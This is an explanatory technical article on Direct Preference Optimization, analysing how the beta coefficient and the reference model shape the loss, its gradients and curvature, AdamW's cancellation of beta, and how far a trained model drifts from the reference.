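# The reference model and the beta coefficient in Direct Preference Optimization: gradients, drift, reference updates and reference-free losses

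## The DPO loss, its reference model and beta

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses, one better than the other, to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure that developers had used until then for the same purpose. DPO spread widely after a slow first few months. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

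The DPO loss compares the model being trained with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The loss also contains a coefficient, beta (β), which manuals commonly describe as controlling how far training may move the model from the reference. This description has a sound basis in the mathematics behind the loss, but it does not necessarily hold in an actual training run.

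### Preference pairs and the starting model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Because these products are tiny for anything longer than a few words, researchers usually work with their natural logarithms, measured in nats. A log-probability of −40 would be typical for a response of a few dozen tokens.

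Each DPO training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen response and "green" as the rejected one. Real pairs are usually less clear-cut. In OpenAI's customer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen response gives the day's high and low, and the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold.

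Before DPO, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate good demonstrations. DPO starts from the resulting SFT model and usually uses a frozen copy of it as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the SFT model also generates two responses to each prompt, and annotators pick the better one. If the pairs come from another model that is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone and using the result as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data.

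### The objective behind the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ meant to reflect human preference. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high score without departing too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

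The left-hand formula also averages over prompts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference, and is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, a typical response from the policy is about $e^3$, or 20, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy generates, so estimating it in the ordinary way requires sampling from the policy.

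The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. In ordinary RLHF, the training program subtracts $\beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward for each response the policy samples.

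### From the objective to the loss

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

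where $Z(x)$, the normalizer, is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

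Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the reward of one is higher by 1. At β = 10, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 52.5%, barely above the reference model's 50%. At β = 1, that probability is 73%, and at β = 0.1, the better response is about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one.

The formula is useless for direct computation, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to obtain $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

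$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\,\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\right].$$

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of its optimal policy. The expression still contains the intractable $Z(x)$, but this term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

The comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons that RLHF already used for fitting reward models. Under it, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference in reward:

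$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Substituting the rearranged formula for both rewards produces two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms with opposite signs, which cancel and leave an expression in terms of the policy and the reference model.

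The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimum and fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

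and training minimizes the average over all pairs. The margin Δ is the amount, in nats, by which the policy favours the chosen over the rejected response more than the reference does. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single response is its implicit reward, so βΔ is the difference between two implicit rewards.

Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions differing only by a prompt-dependent amount lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Exactly one function in each such family has the form of an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this result.

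The reference model makes the DPO loss depend on how much the policy's preference between the chosen and rejected responses has changed from the reference's. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the reference already strongly favours the chosen response, the policy does not have to learn that preference from scratch, but if the reference favours the rejected response, training must first overcome that preference.

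The derivation also assumes a fixed level of annotator noise, which is built into the Bradley–Terry formula above. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes this noise explicit by writing the coefficient in the DPO loss as β = λ/$s$, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and $s$ is the scale of the annotators' noise. The usual convention sets $s$ to 1, so beta is the penalty weight alone. A beta of 0.1 could equally well represent a weak penalty with consistent annotators or a penalty ten times as strong with annotators ten times as noisy.

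### A worked example

Evaluating the loss for one pair takes four log-probabilities. Suppose they are as follows.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | −40 | −43 |
| Reference | −42 | −40 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −3 |

The margin is Δ = 2 − (−3) = 5 nats. Under the reference model, the rejected response's log-probability was 2 nats higher than the chosen one's. Under the policy, the chosen response's is 3 nats higher, a shift of 5 nats. The same four log-probabilities give quite different results at two common settings of beta.

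| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| βΔ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Modelled probability of the observed preference, σ(βΔ) | 0.622 | 0.512 |
| Loss, −log σ(βΔ) | 0.474 | 0.668 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for any β. With β = 0.1, a margin of Δ = 5 nats reduces the loss to 0.474. With β = 0.01, the same margin reduces it only to 0.668, and reaching 0.474 would require a margin of 50 nats.

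### The usual reading of beta

This arithmetic suggests the standard interpretation: a high beta keeps the policy close to the reference, and a low beta lets it move far. For the exact optimum the interpretation is easy to derive. If a fraction $p$ of annotators would prefer the chosen response, the expected loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = $p$, which means

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

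If three out of four annotators prefer the same response in a pair, the optimal margin is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on image-generating models, explains the same effect by noting that a larger β flattens the reweighting factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, which keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference and limits the gain in reward.

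Practical documentation repeats this interpretation but omits the qualification about the optimum. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with their paper describes beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". Its default is 0.1, though they used 0.5 for summarization. Hugging Face uses the same default and tells users that "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model." OpenAI lets customers choose a value between 0 and 2 and describes high values as conservative and low ones as aggressive. Lambert makes the strongest claim, that in DPO the KL distance "is set explicitly by the β parameter".

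Training guides describe beta in ways that seem to conflict. Next to the formula for the loss, Hugging Face describes beta as controlling the strength of the preference signal, which suggests that a higher beta should move the model more. Thinking Machines' guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, also describes beta as controlling preference strength, but calls higher values "more conservative". Both descriptions have some basis, since beta was the weight of a penalty in the original objective and multiplies the margin in the loss.

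The equivalence between the objective and the loss describes where a perfect minimization would end. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves it at the global minimizer for a broad family of losses that includes DPO. An actual run ends after a limited number of steps, whether or not the policy has reached that minimizer. The derivation also places no restriction on the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the correspondence between reward and policy holds for a tabular policy, which can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. A neural network cannot do that, because the same weights produce all its responses.

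DPO training never computes a KL term. It uses four log-probabilities per pair, all for responses already in the dataset, and the policy generates nothing. If both of the policy's log-probabilities in the worked example fell by a further 20 nats, to −60 and −63, each response would be about two billionths as probable as before, but Δ would still be 5 and the loss would be the same. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the KL constraint is "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. But Tang and colleagues show that the restraint such losses exert on a fixed dataset generally differs from the KL divergence in the original objective.

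*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proposes HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs and adds the explicit KL penalty that DPO lacks. Estimating the penalty requires the policy to generate new responses during training, which DPO was meant to avoid. In plain DPO, the KL divergence has to be measured separately. Rafailov and colleagues did this in an experiment on generating positive film reviews, where they tested each policy every 100 training steps and plotted its reward against its KL divergence from the reference. The metrics that Hugging Face lists for its trainer include implicit rewards and margins, but not KL divergence.

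People set beta expecting it to limit how much a model changes. Someone who wants a chatbot to adopt a new tone but otherwise stay the same will read the manuals and raise beta, and someone whose model has hardly changed will lower it. Researchers reason the same way. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the best strength for the KL constraint by trying values of beta from 0.1 down to 0.005. If beta does not reliably control how far the model moves from the reference, a high beta does not ensure a small change, and a comparison between two values may be measuring something other than the strength of a constraint. Kruzhilov calls the usual reading the "KL-control interpretation" and disputes it because beta also multiplies the gradient, and with it the size of each training step.

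## How beta changes the gradient

Each training step adjusts the model's weights by an amount that depends on the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradient over a small batch of pairs, multiplies it by a constant called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, so halving the gradient halves the step. Beta appears in two places in the gradient of the DPO loss. For pairs that the policy has already separated, the two have opposite effects, so lowering beta can either shrink or enlarge the gradient.

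### The multiplier and the sigmoid

The loss for one pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, equals $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Differentiating it with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The derivative is always negative, so increasing a pair's margin always reduces its loss. The derivative's size, βσ(−βΔ), determines how strongly the pair pushes the margin up. The factor β is a plain multiplier, and the sigmoid σ(−βΔ) gives the pair a weight between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes this weight as 1 − σ(βΔ), one minus the modelled probability of the observed preference.

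In the earlier worked example, the margin was 5 nats. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.378 and the derivative has magnitude 0.038. At β = 0.01, the weight rises to 0.488, but the magnitude falls to 0.0049. Cutting beta tenfold therefore shrinks the gradient by a factor of 7.7 rather than 10, because the higher weight partly offsets the lower beta.

The chain rule extends this from the margin to the model's weights θ:

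$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta, \qquad \nabla_\theta\Delta = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The reference model does not appear in $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ because its log-probabilities do not change during training. It affects the loss gradient only through the Δ inside the sigmoid, so for a given policy it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

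Rafailov and colleagues regard the sigmoid weight as essential. It gives most influence to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and little to pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin. They also tried simply raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones, without the weight. On summarization prompts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". (Readers who check the formula should use the main text of their paper. The derivation in the appendix prints the sigmoid's argument with the opposite sign, which would give the most weight to the pairs that need it least.)

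*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) writes out a single SGD step for a simplified policy whose log-probability ratios depend linearly on its weights. The step is ηβσ(−βΔ) times the difference between the two responses' features, where η is the learning rate. At the start of training, the sigmoid is 0.5 for every pair, so the step is proportional to ηβ and halving beta has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

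Kruzhilov shows that the multiplier appears in any loss of the form −log F(βΔ), where F is the cumulative distribution of the annotators' noise, and not only under the Bradley–Terry model. With Gaussian noise, the initial gradient is about 1.6 times as large as with DPO's logistic noise, but it is still proportional to beta. IPO, a related method with a squared loss, is an exception because its initial gradient grows as beta falls.

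### New, misranked and separated pairs

At the start of training every pair has Δ = 0 and a gradient of size β/2. Lowering beta shrinks it in proportion.

A pair is misranked if Δ is negative, which happens when the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one is higher under the policy than under the reference. The weight of a misranked pair is above 0.5 and falls towards 0.5 as beta falls. The multiplier falls too, so lowering beta always shrinks the pair's gradient.

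If Δ is positive, the policy has begun to separate the pair in the right direction, and the weight rises as beta falls. To find out whether the weight or the multiplier prevails, one can hold Δ fixed and differentiate the published gradient once more, this time with respect to beta. With $u = \beta\Delta$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\left[\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}\right] = \frac{1+e^{u}-u\,e^{u}}{(1+e^{u})^2}.$$

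This is zero when $u = 1 + e^{-u}$, whose only solution is u ≈ 1.278. Slightly reducing beta therefore enlarges the gradient if βΔ is above 1.278 and shrinks it if βΔ is below. At the turning point, the modelled probability of the observed preference is 78% and the pair's loss is about 0.25, so a pair's logged loss is enough to tell which side it is on. The largest gradient for any beta at a given positive margin is 0.278/Δ.

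The table gives the size of the derivative, βσ(−βΔ), for a badly misranked pair, a new pair and a well-separated pair.

| β | Δ = −50 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 0.005 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.001 | 0.00051 | 0.0005 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

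As β decreases down the table, the gradient keeps falling for the misranked and new pairs. For the separated pair, it rises by nearly nine orders of magnitude, peaks near β = 0.026 and then falls. At β = 0.5, the separated pair is saturated and has practically no influence on training. At β = 0.001, its weight is almost 0.5, about the same as a new pair's, but the multiplier β is so small that the gradient is lower than at β = 0.1.

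The turning point applies to small changes in beta, since a large cut can take beta past the value at which a pair's gradient is largest. At β = 0.1, a slight reduction enlarges the gradient of every pair with a margin above 12.8 nats, but a reduction to 0.01 enlarges it only for margins above about 31 nats.

Margins of this size occurred in a series of SGD runs by Kruzhilov, where the median margin on held-out pairs was 49 nats at β = 0.01 and 19 nats at β = 0.075. The median pair therefore had a βΔ of about 0.5 at the lower beta, well below the turning point, and about 1.4 at the higher beta, slightly above it. A further cut in beta would have shrunk the median pair's gradient in the first run and enlarged it in the second.

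The policy can still rank a separated pair incorrectly, because the margin measures movement relative to the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a case with β = 1 in which the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 nats below that for the rejected one, and the policy has narrowed the gap to 1 nat. The policy still prefers the rejected response, but Δ is already 2 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. At β = 0.1, the weight would still be 0.45. The paper also shows that the gradient can be no larger than βe^(−βΔ) times the length of $\nabla_\theta\Delta$, so it decays exponentially as the margin grows.

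### Which pairs dominate a batch

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect of beta in SimPO, which has no reference model but applies the same sigmoid to a gap in log-probability per token. They found that raising beta, which earlier work had treated as a scaling factor, strengthens the gradients of misranked pairs and weakens those of well-separated pairs. They describe the weakening as a filter that removes well-separated pairs from training. In their example, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has almost no gradient at β = 10 but is still active at β = 5. The products of beta and gap are 5 and 2.5, the same as for the 50-nat pair in the table at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

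Fan and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result from β-DPO, a variant of DPO that adapts beta to the data. When the model was trained on pairs of similar quality, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate from 43% to 33%. When it was trained on pairs with a large quality gap, the same change raised its win rate from 7% to 31%. In Fan and colleagues' account, pairs of similar quality need a smooth weighting in which every pair contributes, while training on pairs with a large gap works better when misranked pairs count for more and pairs the model already separates count for less. The explanation fits the gradient formula, but win rates also depend on how far each model moved from the reference, so they do not isolate the effect of the weighting.

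Each training step averages over a batch, so the balance between kinds of pairs matters as much as the overall size of the gradient. If 95% of the pairs in a batch have a margin of 50 nats and 5% have a margin of −50, we can add up the sizes from the table, ignoring differences in direction. The misranked pairs supply 89% of the total at β = 0.1, 39% at β = 0.05 and 8% at β = 0.01. The total changes much less, and is 0.0056, 0.0059 and 0.0039 at the same three settings. The gradient norm (the overall length of the gradient) would therefore differ little between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, even though the main source of the training signal shifts from misranked pairs to pairs that are already separated.

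### Lower beta and curvature

The sigmoid also underlies an argument for lowering beta. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, look at the Hessian of the DPO loss, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Writing $s$ for −βΔ, they obtain for each pair a result equivalent to

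$$\nabla_\theta^2 L = w\left[\nabla_\theta^2 s + (1-w)\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^\top\right], \qquad w = \sigma(s).$$

As training separates the pairs, $s$ becomes more negative, σ(s) approaches 0 and the curvature vanishes. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that if training has begun to lower the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, the flat loss can make the decline hard to reverse. They argue that a lower beta keeps σ(s) near 0.5 and prevents the curvature from vanishing.

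The statement about σ(s) is correct, but the conclusion holds only over a limited range, because $s$ itself contains beta. The derivatives of $s$ are −β times the derivatives of Δ. Substituting them gives

$$\nabla_\theta^2 L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta^2\Delta + \beta^2\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta\,(\nabla_\theta\Delta)^\top.$$

The coefficient of $\nabla_\theta^2\Delta$ has the same size as the gradient with respect to the margin, so it also peaks at βΔ ≈ 1.278. The coefficient of the other term contains β² and peaks at βΔ ≈ 2.4. For a pair with a margin of 50 nats, the second coefficient takes the following values.

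| β | σ(−βΔ) | β²σ(−βΔ)σ(βΔ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.05 restores curvature to a saturated pair. Lowering it further to 0.001 brings the sigmoid close to 0.5 but makes the curvature coefficient 700 times smaller than at 0.05. As beta approaches zero, the gradient coefficient shrinks like β/2 and the curvature coefficient like β²/4.

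A higher learning rate could make up for part of this. If the learning rate rises in inverse proportion to beta, the term with $\nabla_\theta^2\Delta$ keeps an effective coefficient near one half. The other term has two factors of beta, and the learning rate cancels only one, so that term still goes to zero as the loss becomes linear in Δ. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude from their experiments that lowering beta is not enough. They replace the reference model during training, which returns Δ to zero and immediately raises the gradient of separated pairs.

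### Measurements at the first step

Kruzhilov checked the prediction for new pairs by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the preference dataset HelpSteer3. All runs used SGD with the same learning rate, with five random seeds for each value of beta from 0.0005 to 0.01. At the first logged step, the mean absolute gradient per weight was 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005, 8.37 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.001 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. Dividing these gradients by beta gives 0.00823, 0.00837 and 0.00822. The ratio was constant to within about 2% over the whole range of beta.

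This result is little more than a check of the algebra, because the policy and the reference are identical at that point for any beta. It also confirms that nothing else in the training program compensates for the multiplier. A slightly later measurement, between steps 100 and 500 of two further runs, already shows a deviation. The ratio was 0.00824 at β = 0.0025 and 0.00717 at β = 0.075, which is 13% lower. At β = 0.075, an average margin of only 3.5 nats would reduce the sigmoid by that much.

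### Why some gradients surge late in training

In some of Kruzhilov's runs, gradients at a small beta grew later in training, although the multiplier and the sigmoid alone would have kept them small. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, the gradient norm surged after a delay in SGD runs with the smaller values of beta. On HelpSteer3, the gradient norm at β = 0.002 overtook that at β = 0.01 after the third pass through the data.

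Beta is constant during a run, so it cannot produce such a rise. Nor can the sigmoid, which falls below 0.5 as a pair separates and can at most double if the pair becomes badly misranked. What remains is $\nabla_\theta\Delta$. Its length, $g$, measures how sensitive the margin is to the model's weights, and for a single pair the gradient norm is exactly

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,g.$$

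Kruzhilov estimated this sensitivity by dividing the measured gradient norm by βσ(−βΔ). In two runs on HelpSteer3, it rose from roughly 250 at the start to 360 or 370 after one pass through the data. In the run with β = 0.0025, the average margin was 21 nats by then, which had barely lowered the sigmoid, so these figures imply a gradient about a third larger than at the start. In the run with β = 0.075, the average margin was 13 nats, which had lowered the sigmoid from 0.5 to 0.27, so the implied gradient is about a fifth smaller despite the higher sensitivity.

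Based on the two runs' median margins of 49 and 70 nats, the run at β = 0.002 needed a sensitivity about four times as high to overtake the run at β = 0.01 in gradient norm. Much larger increases also occur. In a run with the 2.7-billion-parameter model Mamba-2 at β = 0.00001, the gradient norm rose almost 6,000-fold between the first and last measurements.

Part of the growth probably comes from how language models compute probabilities. The network gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, raising its score by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1 - p$ times that amount. The factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%. DPO makes rejected responses less probable, and often chosen ones too, so their log-probabilities become more sensitive to further changes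 in the scores.

LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in these runs, is another likely contributor. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains pairs of small matrices whose product it adds to them. One matrix in each pair normally starts at zero, and until it changes, the other has no effect on the output and receives no gradient. The experiments do not separate these causes. They also measure the gradient of a whole batch, which grows if the gradients of different preference pairs become more aligned, even if no single preference pair becomes more sensitive.

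Higher sensitivity enlarges both the step in the weights and the margin's response to that step. To first order, one SGD step on a single pair raises its margin by ηβσ(−βΔ)g². With a sensitivity of 250, a learning rate of 0.0002 and β = 0.01, the first step would add about 0.06 nats. Increasing the sensitivity to 365 would roughly double that. A run at a small beta can therefore start slowly and speed up later, if it lasts long enough. Kruzhilov also attributes the surge on HH-RLHF partly to noisy preference data and a learning rate five times that of the HelpSteer3 runs.

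### What AdamW cancels

Most people who fine-tune language models do not use plain SGD. A common choice is AdamW, a modification of the Adam optimizer. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the original so that multiplying the gradients by a constant does not change the steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the AdamW update in a form that rearranges to

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \frac{\eta\,\hat m_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}.$$

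For each weight, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients and $\hat v_t$ a running average of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and its default in PyTorch is 10⁻⁸. The factor 1 − ηλ applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

To see what happens to beta, write the gradient as $\beta h_t$, where $h_t$ contains the sigmoid and the sensitivity. The average gradient then contains a factor β, and the average square a factor β². After the square root, Kruzhilov can divide the numerator and the denominator by β, which turns the gradient part of the update into

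$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m^h_t}{\sqrt{\hat v^h_t}+\epsilon/\beta},$$

where the superscript marks averages of $h_t$ instead of the gradient. The multiplier has gone from the numerator and survives only in ε/β. As long as ε/β is much smaller than $\sqrt{\hat v^h_t}$, it makes no practical difference. The two are equal at the threshold

$$\beta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\hat v^h_t}},$$

at which the step is half its full size. At nine times the threshold the step is 10% below full size. Far below the threshold the step is proportional to beta again, as under SGD.

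Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from the gradient norms of two AdamW runs, one on HH-RLHF and one on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of instructions and rated answers.

| Run | Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 2.7B on HH-RLHF | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Ordinary values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.2, are far above all of these thresholds. Even for Mamba-2 at the start of training, β = 0.01 is about 900 times the threshold, and ε reduces the step by only 0.1%. This explains how the multiplier could go unnoticed for so long. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an older optimizer that also divides by a running measure of gradient size, so the multiplier would have been hard to notice in their original experiments too. A larger ε would raise the thresholds, and some developers do increase it for numerical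 stability. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the initial threshold for Mamba-2 would be about 0.001, which would shorten the steps at β = 0.01 by about a tenth.

The thresholds fall during training because the sensitivity grows, so a very small beta slows training most at the beginning. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW at several values of beta. At 10⁻⁶ and below, gradient norms stayed low and the policy stayed close to the reference, whereas the run at 0.001 learned clearly. The threshold only partly explains this. By the formula, a beta of 10⁻⁶ should have reduced the initial step size by about 40%, which hardly seems enough to keep the policy so close to the reference. The estimate uses the root-mean-square gradient over all trained weights, which on this dataset was about four times the mean absolute gradient, so the threshold for many weights was probably higher than the value in the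 table.

AdamW's cancellation of beta also depends on how it handles weight decay. The older practice was to add a decay term λθ to the gradient βh before Adam rescaled it. The sum βh + λθ has no common factor β, so a lower beta would have increased the relative influence of the decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) moved the decay outside the rescaling, which is what the W in AdamW refers to. The decay then has the same strength at every beta and does not interfere with the cancellation.

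The sigmoid does not cancel in the same way. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that Adam's steps are exactly independent of the gradient's scale only if ε is zero and the scaling factor is the same at every step. Beta meets the second condition if it stays fixed during the run, but the sigmoid changes as margins grow and differs from pair to pair. If all pairs saturated at the same slow rate, AdamW would largely make up for the shrinking gradients, with some delay. However, AdamW rescales the gradient only after the pairs have been averaged, so it cannot restore a saturated pair's influence relative to a misranked one. In the batch with 5% misranked pairs, their share still falls from 89% to 8% when beta goes from 0.1 to 0.01. With AdamW, lowering beta within its ordinary range therefore leaves the first steps practically unchanged and lets separated pairs influence training for longer afterwards.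 This is much closer to the behaviour the manuals describe.

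## How far the trained model moves at a given beta

Recent papers disagree about whether a higher beta moves the policy further from the reference or keeps it closer. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) says that larger values enforce stronger updates, while smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) likewise warns that a high beta amplifies updates and causes excessive drift. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) gives the usual account, in which low values make updates aggressive and high values make them conservative.

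The gradient supports both readings. Beta multiplies the gradient, which makes early steps larger at a high beta, while the sigmoid lets margins grow further at a low beta. How far a model has moved by the end of a run depends on both effects, the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Where training stops

Kruzhilov combines the two effects in a simple model. Training on a pair effectively stops once the size of its gradient with respect to the margin, βσ(−βΔ), falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that makes small updates ineffective, including the noise of SGD, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the gradient equal to τ gives $1+e^{\beta\Delta}=\beta/\tau$, so the margin at which training stops is

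$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

The gradient of a new pair is β/2. If β is 2τ or less, this is no larger than the tolerance τ, so in the model the policy never leaves its starting point. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin rises steeply to a peak and then declines. With $v = \beta/\tau - 1$, setting the margin's derivative to zero gives $\log v = 1 + 1/v$, so v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6τ, where the margin is 0.278/τ and βΔ* = log v ≈ 1.278.

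This is the same 1.278 at which a small cut in beta switches from shrinking a pair's gradient to enlarging it. The two values match because a pair stops when its gradient falls to the tolerance. If a slight cut in beta enlarges the gradient at the stopping margin, the margin keeps growing and the model moves further. If the cut shrinks the gradient, the pair would have stopped at a smaller margin.

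With τ = 0.0006, for instance, halving beta from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the stopping margin from 51 to 88 nats, but halving it from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the margin from 424 nats to zero.

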